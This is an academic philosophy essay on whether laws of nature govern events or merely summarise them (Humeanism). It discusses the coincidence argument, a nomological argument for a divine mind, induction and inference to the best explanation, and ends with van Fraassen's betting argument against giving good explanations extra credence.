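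Schwarz is right that this is most of what she learns from the answer. But she also learns that the attraction is not an accident of the charges people happen to have tested and, if governing laws exist, what the attraction depends on. Lawler distinguishes knowing why from understanding why. To understand why the charges attract, she would need to know how the law is connected to what they do, and defenders of governing laws offer only an axiom about that connection. So at best she knows why in a shallow sense. That would still be more than a Humean can offer her, since on the Humean account there is nothing further to know. But she has this knowledge only if governing laws exist, and the main reason for believing in them is the regularity they are supposed to explain.

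### Laws for cases that never arise

Physicists also use laws to predict what would happen in situations nobody has yet produced. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argue that Humeans cannot make sense of this and that experiments would be pointless if Humeanism were true. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that a compass needle lying parallel to a wire turns when a current runs through the wire. Earlier experimenters had tried only needles at right angles to the wire, and those do not turn. Ørsted learned about a law by creating a new situation, as most experimental physicists do.

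Dewar and Weatherall imagine a world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Whenever rock meets paper, the rock particle vanishes, and whenever paper meets scissor, the paper particle does. By chance, rock and scissor have never met. A physicist called Lucy prepares to bring them together but abandons the experiment, and no rock ever meets a scissor. We would normally say that Lucy missed the chance to learn which particle would have vanished. A Humean seems to have to say that there was no such fact to learn, since no event in the mosaic favours either result and so no law covers the case.

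A Humean could answer that the behaviour of the other particles might fit a general scheme that also covers rock and scissor. Real physics is more like this, since its laws cover whole families of interactions. Dewar and Weatherall reply that the law would then hold already, and Lucy could leave the matter to mathematicians. But Lucy and the mathematicians have seen only a tiny part of the mosaic, so they may be wrong about its best summary, and her experiment could show them that they are. Dewar and Weatherall also object that a Humean has no reason to expect a result in one laboratory to match what happens elsewhere, but that objection is about induction and applies to all observations, not only experiments.

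They also consider what happens if Lucy does go ahead. On the Humean account, her result helps make the law what it is, so they compare her knowledge to that of a craftsman who knows how a clock works because he built it. The comparison overstates the problem, because Lucy decides only that the particles will meet, not which of them wins.

The abandoned experiment is harder for Humeans to deal with, and it resembles an older objection. Bhogal describes a universe that contains only one particle, moving forever in a straight line at constant speed. Newton's laws might hold there, or the only law might be that everything moves this way. The two possibilities agree about everything that ever happens but disagree about what a second particle would have done. Most Humeans reply that at least one of them isn't genuine, and accept that this goes against common opinion. Bhogal prefers to say that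 both are possible in the sense that matters to scientists, though a Humean must deny that both are possible in the strictest sense.

Dewar and Weatherall conclude that any good account of laws must meet two conditions. The regularities in different regions must all belong to one system, and that system must settle what would happen if somebody made a small change somewhere. They think that most governing accounts meet both conditions, and they don't choose between them. They also suggest that the two conditions might be enough. A law would then be a regularity that holds in actual cases and would also hold in cases that never arise. This would give Lucy something to discover, but it would explain very little about why rock would beat scissor. Someone could accept that laws reach beyond actual events, as experimenters seem to assume, and still not know whether anything makes events conform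 to them.

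## Whether regularity without governing laws would be a coincidence

Humeans hold that nothing explains the most basic regularities in nature. Chen calls this view highly revisionary, and many critics think they can show that it is also improbable. They say it would be an incredible coincidence for events to fall into patterns if nothing made them do so. The patterns would then be evidence that something produces them, even for someone who cannot say how laws govern.

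### Five royal flushes

*The Nomological Argument for the Existence of God*, by Hildebrand and Metcalf, introduces the reasoning with an example. You are playing poker with Al, who deals himself five royal flushes in a row. In Texas Hold 'Em, a fair deal gives a player this hand about once in 31,000 times, so the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3 × 10²². Suppose you had put the chance that Al would cheat at one in a million, and the chance that a cheat would be so brazen at only one in a thousand. The five hands are then about 3 × 10¹⁹ times more likely if Al cheated than if he dealt fairly. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of about 30 trillion to 1 that he cheated. Your guesses about his character hardly matter, because no reasonable guess is small enough to offset a ratio of that size.

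Hildebrand and Metcalf reason about nature in the same way:

1. On the Humean account, no event requires or excludes any other, so every arrangement of events is possible.
2. Orderly arrangements make up a tiny share of the possible ones.
3. Nothing in a Humean world favours the orderly arrangements, so if the Humean account is true, the probability of order is tiny.
4. If something governs events, order is far more probable.
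5. The governing hypothesis may have a lower prior than the Humean one, but not lower by more than a few factors of ten.
6. We observe a great deal of order, so something probably governs events.

The support offered for the fifth step is that both hypotheses are very general, that able philosophers defend each of them, and that metaphysics is hard. The second step rests on counting. Filomeno, in *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?*, writes a world's history as a string of *N* binary digits and calls it orderly if some program shorter than the string can produce it. There are 2^*N* strings, but fewer than 2^(*N* − 20) programs that are more than 20 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can have such a program. Lazarovici (2020), in *Typical Humean worlds have no laws*, proves a similar result for a much wider range of worlds. Almost all possible Humean worlds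 are so irregular that no summary of them is simple enough to contain laws in Lewis's sense.

Improbability alone proves nothing, since any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is exactly as improbable as 100 heads. Evan Fales replied in 1990 that a regular sequence would have been probable if one kind of event necessitated another, whereas no such hypothesis is available for a jumble. Hildebrand (2011) objected in *Empiricism, Natural Regularity, and Necessity* that a hypothesis specific enough to predict one exact regularity may have a prior probability so low that it cancels the gain from predicting it. Hildebrand therefore compared very general hypotheses by how well they predict order of any kind, which is why the steps above never mention gravity or sunrises.

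The world's order can be evidence even though we already know the world is orderly. To weigh that evidence, we compare how probable the order was under each hypothesis before anyone observed it. If the order couldn't be evidence because its probability is now 1, then Al's opponents could never suspect him, because they have already seen the cards.

### A world of 100 events

The strength of the argument depends on the third step. A world whose whole history consists of 100 events, each either A or B, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories (about 1.27 × 10³⁰), and in two of these all the events are alike. If a Humean gives every history equal credence, the probability of "all alike" is about 1.6 in 10³⁰. A rival hypothesis on which something forces the events to be alike could start with a prior of one in a billion and still be favored by more than 10²⁰ to 1 after all the events were observed to be alike.

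Carnap's other rule gives equal credence to each possible number of As, from 0 to 100. The events are all alike only if that number is 0 or 100, so the probability that they are all alike is 2/101, or about 0.02. Order then multiplies the odds of the rival hypothesis by only about 50, which would raise a credence of one in a thousand to about 5 per cent. Hildebrand argued in 2011 that order supports governing laws whichever of these rules we adopt, but in this example the support differs in strength by a factor of about 10²⁸.

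Carnap's rule makes perfect regularity improbable in a large world. With *N* events, it gives "all alike" a probability of 2/(*N* + 1), which is about 2 in a million for a million events and keeps shrinking as *N* grows. A Humean who wants order to be unsurprising in a universe as large as ours has to assign some of her prior credence directly to order, as Jeffreys did for the hypothesis that a regularity always holds.

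Now suppose that governing laws exist, and that any possible history could be imposed by a law. One law requires an A every time, while another requires an A every time except at the 37th and 61st events, which must be Bs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such laws, and if we give them all equal credence, the probability that the law requires all events to be alike is again 1.6 in 10³⁰. Whichever law held would guarantee what happened, but the hypothesis that there is a law makes order no more probable than the Humean account does.

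Schwarz raised this difficulty in *Do laws explain regularities?*, asking why critics spread their credence evenly over histories but not over laws, when there are far more complicated laws than simple ones. Hildebrand and Metcalf, who reject Humeanism, agree that the difficulty is real. In their example, Al again receives five royal flushes, this time on a 1980s computer. He assures you that the computer shuffles by a fixed procedure, so his hands had a probability of 1. This shouldn't reassure you, because hardly any shuffling procedures deal one player five royal flushes, and it would be just as surprising for the machine to have one of them as for the hands to come up by chance.

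A believer in governing laws must therefore also prefer simple laws. She might give a credence of 0.1 to the two laws that make all the events alike and divide the rest among the other laws. But a Humean could give the same 0.1 to the two histories in which all the events are alike. The table shows how many times more probable "all alike" is on the governing account than on the Humean one, for each combination of rules the two sides might follow.

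| | Governing: every law equal | Governing: 0.1 on the "all alike" laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Humean: every history equal** | 1 | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| **Humean: 0.1 on the "all alike" histories** | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1 |

If governing laws and Humean histories are both given a preference for simplicity, or neither is, order is no evidence for either account. The coincidence argument works only if governing laws get that preference and Humean histories do not, so its defenders have to give a reason for the difference.

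### Too little structure and too much

The same problem lies behind Hildebrand's complaint, in *Can Primitive Laws Explain?* (2013), that basic laws need not be orderly. Hildebrand and Metcalf call it the peril of insufficient structure. Maudlin and John Carroll, another defender of basic laws, both say that only general statements can be laws, which seems to remove the danger. Hildebrand and Metcalf reply that this only moves the improbability from the likelihood to the prior. In the 100-event world, someone might have a credence of 0.5 that there is a basic law of some sort. Multiplying this by the likelihood of 1.6 in 10³⁰ gives about 8 in 10³¹. If she now considers only the laws that make all events alike, the likelihood rises to 1, but her prior for this narrower hypothesis is 8 in 10³¹, so the product is the same. Humeans could make the same move by redefining their view as "nothing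 governs events, and events are orderly".

This reply assumes that she begins with equal credence in every law. Chen instead takes the preference for simple laws as basic, which lets him predict order from governing laws. But that preference is an assumption about what to believe. It makes order probable, and the claim that laws govern adds nothing to the prediction.

Armstrong's relations between properties do better, because they can't single out the 37th event. Hildebrand's thesis shows how much difference this makes with an example of two objects, each of which may have a property F, a property G, both or neither. If we leave out the case in which neither object has either property, there are 15 possible states. F and G go together without exception in three of them. With equal credence in every state, the Humean likelihood of that regularity is 3/15, or 0.2.

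The governing-law account adds two possible laws, "whatever has F must have G" and "whatever has G must have F", which may hold separately or together. The first law alone allows 8 of the 15 states, the second alone also allows 8, and the two together allow only the 3 regular ones. The 3 regular states appear under each set of laws, so 9 of the 19 combinations of laws and states are regular, which gives the regularity a likelihood of about 0.47. The ratio between the two accounts' likelihoods grows with the number of objects. With ten objects, the same method gives the regularity a likelihood of about 0.001 on the Humean account and about 0.026 on the governing-law account.

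Here the gain comes from a view about what laws are, not from a stated preference for simple laws. But it depends on which properties a law may connect. If laws could connect artificial properties like grue, or could be arbitrarily complicated, every jumble would have a law requiring it.

Hildebrand and Metcalf think that theories of this type have the opposite problem of too much structure. They grant that such theories make simple patterns like "all Fs are Gs" probable. But they want to explain regularities that scientists can state only mathematically, and philosophers have found many of these hard to express as connections between properties. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers endlessly many masses and distances. If each necessary connection links one pair of masses at one distance with one force, the law consists of endlessly many connections, and it would be a new coincidence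 that they all fit a single formula. Idealised laws also cause trouble, in addition to the difficulties with conservation laws and the universe's first moment. Philosophers have proposed solutions to each problem, but Hildebrand and Metcalf know of no theory that solves them all satisfactorily.

They admit that someone may yet devise one, but they suspect that any theory flexible enough to include all these laws will also allow disorderly ones, and so fall back into the first peril. This suspicion is reasonable for existing theories, but it doesn't show that nobody can find a middle way.

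### A mind that prefers order

As a middle way, they propose a powerful, intelligent being who decides how properties are distributed in the world. It need not be all-powerful, all-knowing or good, and need not care about people. It could choose any law that a physicist might write down, which avoids the second peril. The proposal avoids the first only if such a being is fairly likely to want order.

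Their argument depends on spreading credence over the being's preferences rather than over possible worlds. Suppose that, in the 100-event world, the being is equally likely to want all the events alike, to want As and Bs to alternate, or to want no pattern at all. The probability that all the events are alike is then one third, even though only two of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible histories are of that kind, because all the patternless histories fall under a single preference.

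Hildebrand and Metcalf give three reasons for thinking that most of the preferences a mind could have require order:

- Anything that matters morally, whether good or evil, seems to involve conscious beings, and these depend on something as elaborate and regular as a brain. So even a malicious creator would have a use for regularities.
- Order offers more variety to someone with tastes. If a computer coloured each dot of a picture at random, nearly all the pictures would look like the same grey noise, whereas orderly pictures can differ in many interesting ways.
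- Orderly things have more short descriptions. We can describe the digits 01 written out 24 times as "01, 24 times" or as "0101, 12 times", but to specify a typical jumble of 48 digits we have to list them all. A being that chose among short descriptions would therefore tend to choose order.

Critics of similar arguments doubt that anyone can tell what a god would create. Neil Manson suggests that the probabilities may be inscrutable. Hildebrand and Metcalf answer that they need only a rough inequality, just as a prosecutor can show that a defendant was probably at the scene without calculating a figure. They add that if a god might have unknown reasons for preferring disorder, it might just as well have unknown reasons for preferring order. Neil Sinhababu has imagined electrons and protons that love one another, which suggests that a god could create valuable minds without brains. Hildebrand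 and Metcalf reply that these particles would still need regular forces to have feelings about.

Hildebrand and Metcalf's evidence about minds is weaker. They observe that bowerbirds, chimpanzees and humans all value order in some way, and that more intelligent creatures value it more. But these animals evolved in an orderly world, where noticing patterns helped them find food and avoid danger, so their preferences tell us little about a mind that existed before there was any order to notice. The list of preferences is also open to the old objection to the principle of indifference. Instead of one preference for "no pattern", we could list a separate preference for every jumble, and the probability of regularity would again be tiny. Hildebrand and Metcalf would reply that minds don't have such fine-grained preferences, which is true of the minds we know.

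The being's prior also has to be high enough. They estimate it by dividing the possible theories into groups that seem equally modest and coherent:

1. Either something governs events or nothing does.
2. If something does, it acts on events from outside or belongs to them.
3. It is either basic or open to further analysis.
4. The analysis might cite properties, intentions, or something nobody has thought of.

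If we split our credence equally each time, an outside mind gets 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/24. Hildebrand and Metcalf decline to put a number on the prior, and claim only that it isn't negligible. They claim that order supports the being's existence better than it supports the leading alternatives, not that the being probably exists.

They offer doubters a conditional version of the result: if order can show that any governing theory is better than Humeanism, it shows that we should accept a divine mind. They say they know Humeans who would love to be able to assert this conditional. Someone who accepts the conditional but finds a divine mind incredible has a reason to distrust the coincidence argument.

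A Humean might also wonder whether accepting such a mind would let her escape the charge of coincidence. On his blog in 2020, Alexander Pruss noted that counting worlds gives evidence against Humeans only if nothing outside the world explains its order. Since Humeans can't accept a divine cause that makes things happen, he suggested that they could adopt Kenneth Pearce's view that God explains the world without causing it. Pruss soon withdrew the suggestion, because the explanation works only if God exists necessarily, and Humeans reject that sort of necessity. Pearce replied that a person can be a Humean about causation alone and accept other kinds of explanation. That seems right, but such a person no longer claims that nothing explains the pattern of events.

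### Would observers see order anyway?

Another reply to the coincidence argument appeals to neither a god nor laws. If the universe is large enough, some region of it will be orderly by chance. Living things can't exist in chaos, so any observer will be in such a region. We should therefore expect to observe order even if most of the universe is disordered, just as a fisherman whose net has wide holes should expect to catch only large fish.

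The reply is sound, but it explains too little of the order we find. Suppose that in the 100-event world observers can exist only if the first 20 events are alike. They should not be surprised that those events match. But with equal credence in every history, the probability that the other 80 events also match is 1 in 2⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. Hildebrand's thesis and the paper with Metcalf both make this objection. If order were a lucky accident that allowed us to exist, we should expect only about as much of it as life requires. In fact we find it wherever we look. Hydrogen in galaxies billions of light years away shows the same pattern of spectral lines as hydrogen on earth, though life here did not require this.

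Hildebrand adds that a Humean who relied on this reply should also expect the order in our region to end very soon, and asks whether anybody believes that. A referee suggested to Hildebrand and Metcalf that physicists may already have found where the order ends, because known laws break down at very high energies. Hildebrand and Metcalf answered that when a law fails, scientists normally conclude that they had the wrong law and look for a better one. This habit could be mistaken, but it has served scientists well. For example, the odd motion of Mercury turned out to follow Einstein's equation.

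### Must a Humean expect disorder?

Each of these calculations against the Humean assumes equal credence in every history, and Filomeno's paper defends that assumption. Critics of the principle of indifference say that ignorance is no basis for deciding how to spread credence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin doesn't know that it is fair, and may not even know whether landing on its edge is a possible outcome. Filomeno concedes that suspending judgement is often safer in such cases, but holds that the Humean's case is special. The Humean thinks every rearrangement of events is possible, so she knows the complete list of possible histories. She also believes that no process selected the actual history, so on her view there is no hidden bias to overlook.

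To show that equal credence is positively reasonable, Filomeno borrows an argument from Richard Pettigrew about accuracy. Suppose exactly one of two claims is true. We can measure inaccuracy by subtracting each credence from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, squaring the results and adding them. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 always have an inaccuracy of 0.5. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 have an inaccuracy of 0.08 if the favoured claim is true, but 1.28 if it is false. Equal credences have the smallest worst-case inaccuracy, and the same holds for any finite list of claims of which exactly one is true. Filomeno limits the conclusion to finite worlds because there is no single correct way to divide up infinitely many histories.

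This argument supports equal credence in every sequence as a cautious way to avoid being badly wrong, not as an estimate of what is probable. Someone who starts with those credences can't learn from experience. Filomeno sets this problem aside on the ground that the argument concerns credences before any evidence comes in. But Humeans and their opponents both use their starting credences when the evidence arrives, and no scientist reasons as if every sequence were equally probable. If Humeans had to start with equal credences, that would be a powerful objection to them, but whether they have to is the point in dispute.

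The Humean's claim that nothing in the world favours orderly histories over disorderly ones is about the territory. Her critics conclude that she should give orderly histories very low credence, which is a claim about her map. This inference requires the rule that her credences must be equal wherever nothing in the world favours one possibility over another. She can reject that rule and say that it is reasonable to start with more credence in simple histories, even though nothing makes them happen. Chen holds that philosophers need a preference for simplicity whatever they think laws are, so he cannot consistently deny her one.

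Critics may compare her to a poker player who gives a high prior to the hypothesis that the deal was fair and still produced five royal flushes, but the probabilities in the two cases have different sources. The figure of 1 in 31,000 comes from the make-up of the pack and from what people have learned about shuffled cards over centuries of dealing them. Nobody has watched worlds come into being, so the figure of 1.6 in 10³⁰ comes entirely from a decision about how to spread credence. Hildebrand and Metcalf acknowledge that shared background knowledge makes the poker probabilities uncontroversial, and say that the game is only an aid to thought.

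Schwarz (2024), in *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, goes further and claims that the Humean needs fewer assumptions than Chen does. The Humean needs to assume only that the mosaic probably has a simple and informative summary. A believer in basic laws has to assume that the laws are probably simple and informative, that whatever they dictate actually happens, and that our expectations should match any chances they specify. Even these assumptions don't guarantee an orderly world, because the laws might cover ordinary matter but not some ghostly extra stuff that behaves without any pattern. To rule that out, Schwarz argues, the believer in basic laws must also assume that the mosaic as a whole probably has a simple summary, which is the Humean's assumption.

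Chen could answer that good laws have to be informative, so laws that ignored half of what exists would be poor ones. This makes ghostly disorder less likely but doesn't rule it out, since even the best available laws might leave something out. Schwarz therefore seems right that people who accept basic laws still have to assume that the world is orderly. Builes argues in *The Ineffability of Induction* that both Humeans and their usual opponents can justify expectations about the future only by adopting extremely strong probabilistic biases that they have no motivation for.

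A Humean who openly assigns a high prior to order need not find regularity surprising, and she can't fairly be accused of believing in a coincidence of 1 in 10³⁰, but she still has no explanation for the regularity. If a friend you trust tells you before the game that Al will get five royal flushes, you won't be surprised when he does, but you will want to know how he did it. The Humean answers that in nature's case there was no dealer and no trick. Her prior gives her a reason to expect a pattern, but she has never claimed that it explains why there is one.

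## Whether explaining a regularity justifies expecting it to continue

A Humean who starts with a high prior for order can expect tomorrow's sunrise while believing that nothing explains the most basic regularities behind it. Many philosophers think she has to give up either that expectation or that belief. On their view, we may expect a pattern to continue only if we think something explains it, even if we don't know what.

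Coincidences make this view attractive. Bhogal mentions in *Induction and the Glue of the World* that between 2000 and 2009 the amount of cheese Americans ate closely matched the number who died by becoming tangled in their bedsheets. Nobody would use cheese consumption to forecast such deaths, because nobody thinks anything connects the two. Suppose researchers find that everyone in their sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia. If they conclude that this is a fluke, they should stop expecting the pattern in people outside the sample. They can go on expecting it if they think the gene causes anaemia, or something else causes both, or there is some explanation they haven't found.

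### From a record to a law

The philosopher Gilbert Harman popularized the name "inference to the best explanation" in 1965 for accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, takes all inductive reasoning to work this way. We may infer that all emeralds are green only if that is the most plausible explanation of why the emeralds we have seen are green. Predictions involve comparing explanations too. Someone who stirs sugar into her tea expects it to dissolve because she thinks its solubility will explain what happens. Rival hypotheses, such as that the tea is ice-cold or already holds as much sugar as it can, would explain its *not* dissolving.

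Harman lets a generalisation explain its own instances. Armstrong, who took laws to be relations between properties, denied that it can, and asked what good reason anyone could have to think the world regular if it contains nothing except regularities. Beebee (2011), in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*, describes his own answer as an inference in two stages:

1. All the Fs that anyone has observed have been Gs. The best explanation is that it is a law that Fs are Gs, which for Armstrong means that being F necessitates being G. So we infer that law.
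2. If being F necessitates being G, then every F is a G, including the Fs that nobody has observed.

The second stage is a deduction, so the argument's success depends on the first. Armstrong thought that someone who takes a law to be just a regularity cannot complete the first stage. For her, the law is only the fact that the observed Fs are Gs and the unobserved Fs are Gs. The first half repeats the fact she wanted to explain. The second half is about other Fs, and the colour of emeralds still in the ground does not explain why the ones in a jeweller's window are green.

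The British philosopher John Foster defended a similar argument. Suppose a machine has tossed a coin many times and it has always come up heads. If we know nothing else about the machine, we should infer that it is biased, and so expect the next toss to be heads. If we know that it is unbiased, we should attribute the run to chance, and we have no more reason to expect heads than tails. A review of Foster's book *The Divine Lawmaker* accepts this but asks how we learned that the machine was unbiased, since that may have required induction.

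Beebee points out that Humeans can explain most regularities the same way everybody else does. A good explanation of why emus don't fly, for example, would mention their weight and the size of wing that a bird so heavy would need. It needn't mention necessary connections. So Armstrong has an advantage, at most, with regularities that nothing more general explains.

### A connection that has held so far

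For the sake of argument, Beebee allows that inference to the best explanation is rational and that necessary connections are the best explanation of basic regularities. She objects that we have observed only that Fs have been Gs *so far*. A necessary connection that has held so far would explain this just as well as one that holds forever, but it doesn't imply that even the next F will be a G. To infer the permanent connection, we would have to assume that what has held so far will continue to hold, which is the assumption Hume questioned.

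Beebee sees no reason why a necessity could not hold for a while and then lapse, since Armstrong thought that the relation between F and G might never have held at all. She imagines a God who glues the two properties together at the beginning of time and removes the glue a few billion years later. If someone insists that a relation that can lapse doesn't deserve to be called necessity, we can define another relation that guarantees only that Fs are Gs until a certain date, and ask why the evidence favours Armstrong's relation over this one. Armstrong himself allowed that there might be "cosmic epochs" with different laws.

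Armstrong's defenders can say that a permanent connection is the simpler hypothesis, because if the connection lapses we would have to give a date, and any date would be arbitrary. Beebee replies that we can suppose the connection has held "so far" without giving a date. An injury to its best striker can be a good explanation of why a football team has stopped scoring, even if it leaves open when he will be back. Foster thought that a law with a limited period would be "inherently more puzzling", since nothing could tell us why one moment should matter so much. Beebee answers that it puzzles us because we already expect the future to be like the past, and a sceptic wants to know what entitles us to expect that. She gives the same answer about predictive power, which scientists rightly value in a theory but which a sceptic who doubts all predictions will not count as a merit.

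Beebee is right that the record cannot favour a permanent connection over one that lapses tomorrow, because both give the record a probability of 1. But "a connection has held so far" isn't a rival to "a connection always holds", since the second claim entails the first. The weaker claim is therefore at least as probable, but nobody thinks that this alone is a reason to believe nothing stronger. The rivals of the permanent connection are connections that lapse at particular times, and how we divide our credence among them depends on our priors. We already had the same choice between "the sun always rises" and "the sun rises 10,000 times and never again" before anyone mentioned necessity. Someone who prefers simple hypotheses will favour the permanent connection and expect the sunrise, but she could have applied that preference directly to the sunrises.

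### Do Humeans have a special problem?

Beebee concludes that Humeans and their opponents are in equal trouble with induction. Bhogal accepts her criticism of Armstrong but rejects this conclusion. He distinguishes convincing a sceptic, which nobody can do, from building a coherent view that allows us to know about the future and appeals to its own supporters. Armstrong can do the second, because he can say that an unchanging law best explains the record, and nothing else he believes counts against this. Physicists rarely take seriously the suggestion that the constants of physics change over time, though Paul Dirac considered it in 1937.

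Bhogal thinks that Humeans can't do this, though the most obvious argument against them fails. That argument says that Humeans find no explanation for the patterns we have observed, and so should not expect them to continue. But Humeans explain smaller patterns by larger ones. Suppose that history will contain 10,000 ravens, all of them black, and that someone who has seen 20 expects the next five to be black. If she is right, a Humean can explain why those 25 are black by the larger pattern that includes them. Bhogal therefore aims his argument at patterns that are not part of any larger one:

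1. Suppose we think that nothing would explain a wider pattern even if it held. Then we should not expect the pattern we have observed to extend to it, unless we have special information.
2. Humeans think that nothing would explain the most general regularities, whatever they turn out to be.
3. Humeans have no special information that these regularities will hold.
4. So Humeans should not expect the patterns we have observed to extend to the most general regularities.

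By special information he means something like a trustworthy oracle's word that a fluke will continue. The conclusion still allows the Humean to make predictions about the next five ravens. But if the conservation of energy is one of the most general regularities, she should not infer that energy is conserved everywhere and always just because it has been conserved in every interaction physicists have checked.

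The first step is that we should expect a pattern to extend only as far as its explanation does. If the gene and anaemia went together only because researchers chose a biased sample, the researchers have an explanation but should not expect the same pattern outside the sample. Bhogal also adapts an example from Galen Strawson. A computer sets the colour of every dot on a screen at random, ten times a second, and by an extraordinary fluke the screen shows a woman coming into a house and putting the kettle on. Anyone who knows how the screen works should expect the picture to dissolve at once. But if the computer shows a real film for five minutes before it starts choosing colours at random, a viewer who knows this should, two minutes in, expect three more minutes of film.

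These examples are persuasive, but in each we know something about how the pattern arose or was found. We know a random device colours the dots, so the colours so far are no evidence about the next ones. We know somebody found the match between cheese and bedsheets by comparing a huge number of statistics, some of which were bound to agree by chance. A Humean knows nothing of this kind about the history of the world. She thinks nothing produced the world's order, which is different from thinking a random device did. Bhogal himself says the screen isn't closely analogous to the Humean's world.

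In an earlier paper Beebee seems to have relied on a similar difference. She agreed that we can't predict anything on Strawson's screen, but said that we take ourselves to know that the universe is incredibly ordered. Bhogal objects that if we really thought its order so far was a fluke, we should lose confidence in that belief, just as a viewer who believes that computer screens show orderly pictures should stop believing it of this screen once she learns how it works. But the viewer learns that the screen's dots are independent of one another, and the Humean has learned nothing similar about events. Bhogal, who admits in his last paragraph that he is a Humean, hopes to show that his first step does not apply to the most general regularities, and says that this would take a very substantial argument. The difference between an unexplained pattern and a random one seems a good starting point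 for that argument.

### Indifference about what comes first

Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives a different argument that Humeans should be sceptics. He begins with the old problem that the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible times, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and a time under an hour and a half means a speed above 66⅔. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible speeds, the probability is 2/3.

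Huemer proposes that we apply the principle to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. Sue's speed explains how long she took, so the answer is 2/3. In another example, someone draws a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. If we started with the lamp, we would say the probability that it is on is 1/2. But the marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so we should start with the three colours and say 1/3, which seems right.

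Suppose that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, which depends on the laws of nature. If the laws govern events, the chance comes first in the order of explanation, so we should spread our credence evenly over its possible values. Laplace derived his rule of succession from this assumption. On the Humean account, events come first, because the laws only summarise them. Huemer thinks that we should then give equal credence to every sequence of events, and someone who does that never learns from experience. He counts this as a reason to reject Humean views.

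Huemer also tries to avoid Laplace's result that no amount of evidence supports "always". He argues that an outcome with a chance of 1 is different from an outcome that must happen. In an endless series of trials, five failures are compatible with a chance of 1 but not with a law that forbids failure. So he gives a credence of 1/4 to the hypothesis that the outcome must happen, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it can't, and spreads the remaining half evenly over the possible chances. After *n* successes in a row,

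P(the outcome must happen) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 3),

which is 98 per cent after 97 successes. The drawback, as he admits, is that one success is enough to make the probability of another 5/6, which he finds scarcely believable. He suggests adding further possibilities, such as that no law covers the case at all, to slow the learning down.

His argument against Humeans depends on the chance of a sunrise staying the same from day to day. Suppose instead that each day has its own chance, and that these chances explain the sunrises rather than the reverse. If we are indifferent about each day's chance separately, past sunrises are no evidence about tomorrow's chance, and the probability of another sunrise is 1/2 however many we have seen. So treating laws or chances as prior to events avoids scepticism only if we also assume that they are constant, which is the assumption Beebee asked Armstrong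 to justify. A Humean can also refuse to be indifferent about sequences of events, as she could in reply to the charge that she believes in a cosmic coincidence.

Huemer's rule also has a practical difficulty. Under it, chemists who knew about atoms but nothing smaller would have divided their credence evenly among the possible properties of atoms. When they learned that atoms have parts, the rule would have required them to start again with the parts instead of updating by Bayes' rule. Huemer accepts this, and compares it to the way people must correct their credences when somebody proves a theorem they had doubted.

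### How anyone learns what the laws are

In 2005 John Earman and John Roberts argued that Humeans have the advantage in explaining how we can learn the laws. If laws are something beyond events, two theories can agree about everything that ever happens and still disagree about which truths are laws, so no observation could decide between them. Humeans avoid this problem because they hold that events determine what the laws are.

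Chen replies that nobody observes all the events. Everything that people will ever record covers only a tiny part of the universe, and covers it only roughly. A world that obeys Einstein's equation could differ from another world only in how many particles there are in a small region of a distant galaxy that nobody ever looks at. The second world would break the equation and have a different best summary, but its inhabitants would have the same evidence. Lewis's definition mentions simplicity, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the definition guarantees only that the laws are the best summary there is, and the best summary of a messy world would be hopelessly complicated. Humeans must therefore assume, as Chen does, that the laws are probably simple, and Chen concludes that neither side has better access to them.

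In *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, Schwarz agrees that Humeans need such a principle, but he says they need only one, that the history of events is probably orderly. He thinks believers in basic laws need three or four, because they must also make assumptions about the laws, including that our credences should match any chances the laws specify. Schwarz finds this assumption about chances especially hard to justify, because we never observe basic chances, and any claim about them is logically compatible with anything we observe. Huemer uses the assumption without defending it when he takes the credence in *n* successes, given a chance of θ, to be θⁿ. Schwarz claims that Humeans do not need it as an extra assumption, though not all philosophers agree.

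Schwarz defends the principle that events are orderly by looking at what people infer. Having found that several samples of gold melt at about 1,064 degrees Celsius, we conclude that other samples will too. This conclusion is about gold, not laws. Someone could reach it by inferring a law from the samples and then deducing from the law how other samples will behave, as Armstrong did. But the laws might not cover whatever determines melting points, just as they might not cover some ghostly kind of matter, so Schwarz thinks anyone who reasons this way must also assume that the events themselves are orderly.

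If both the Humean and the believer in basic laws have to assume that events are orderly, that assumption justifies both in expecting the next sample to melt at the same temperature, and the laws are not needed for this expectation. The Humean has fewer principles, but that does not prove the Humean right, since a believer in basic laws may think the extra ones are worth having for the explanation they provide.

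### Does a good explanation deserve extra credence?

This leaves open whether the quality of an explanation gives us any reason to believe it beyond its prior probability and how well it predicts the evidence. Van Fraassen thinks it doesn't, and regards simplicity and explanatory power as practical merits. In 1989 he argued that someone who gives good explanations more credence than Bayes' rule does exposes herself to a guaranteed loss.

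Suppose a scientist gives equal credence to two rival hypotheses. A test comes out positive 60 per cent of the time if the first is true and 40 per cent if the second is. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should raise her credence in the first to 0.6, but her policy is to raise it to 0.7 because the first explains the result better. A bookmaker who knows her policy can proceed as follows.

- Before the test, he pays her $60 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him $100 if the first hypothesis is true. They agree to cancel the sale if the test is negative. She thinks this is fair, because she now gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.6 on the supposition that the test is positive.
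- He also persuades her to bet $5, at even odds, that the test will be positive. This too is fair by her lights, since she thinks a positive result exactly as likely as not.
- If the test is negative, she loses the $5.
- If it is positive, she wins $5. But she now thinks that the ticket is worth $70, so she buys it back at that price and loses $10 on it.

She is $5 worse off either way, and she could have foreseen it.

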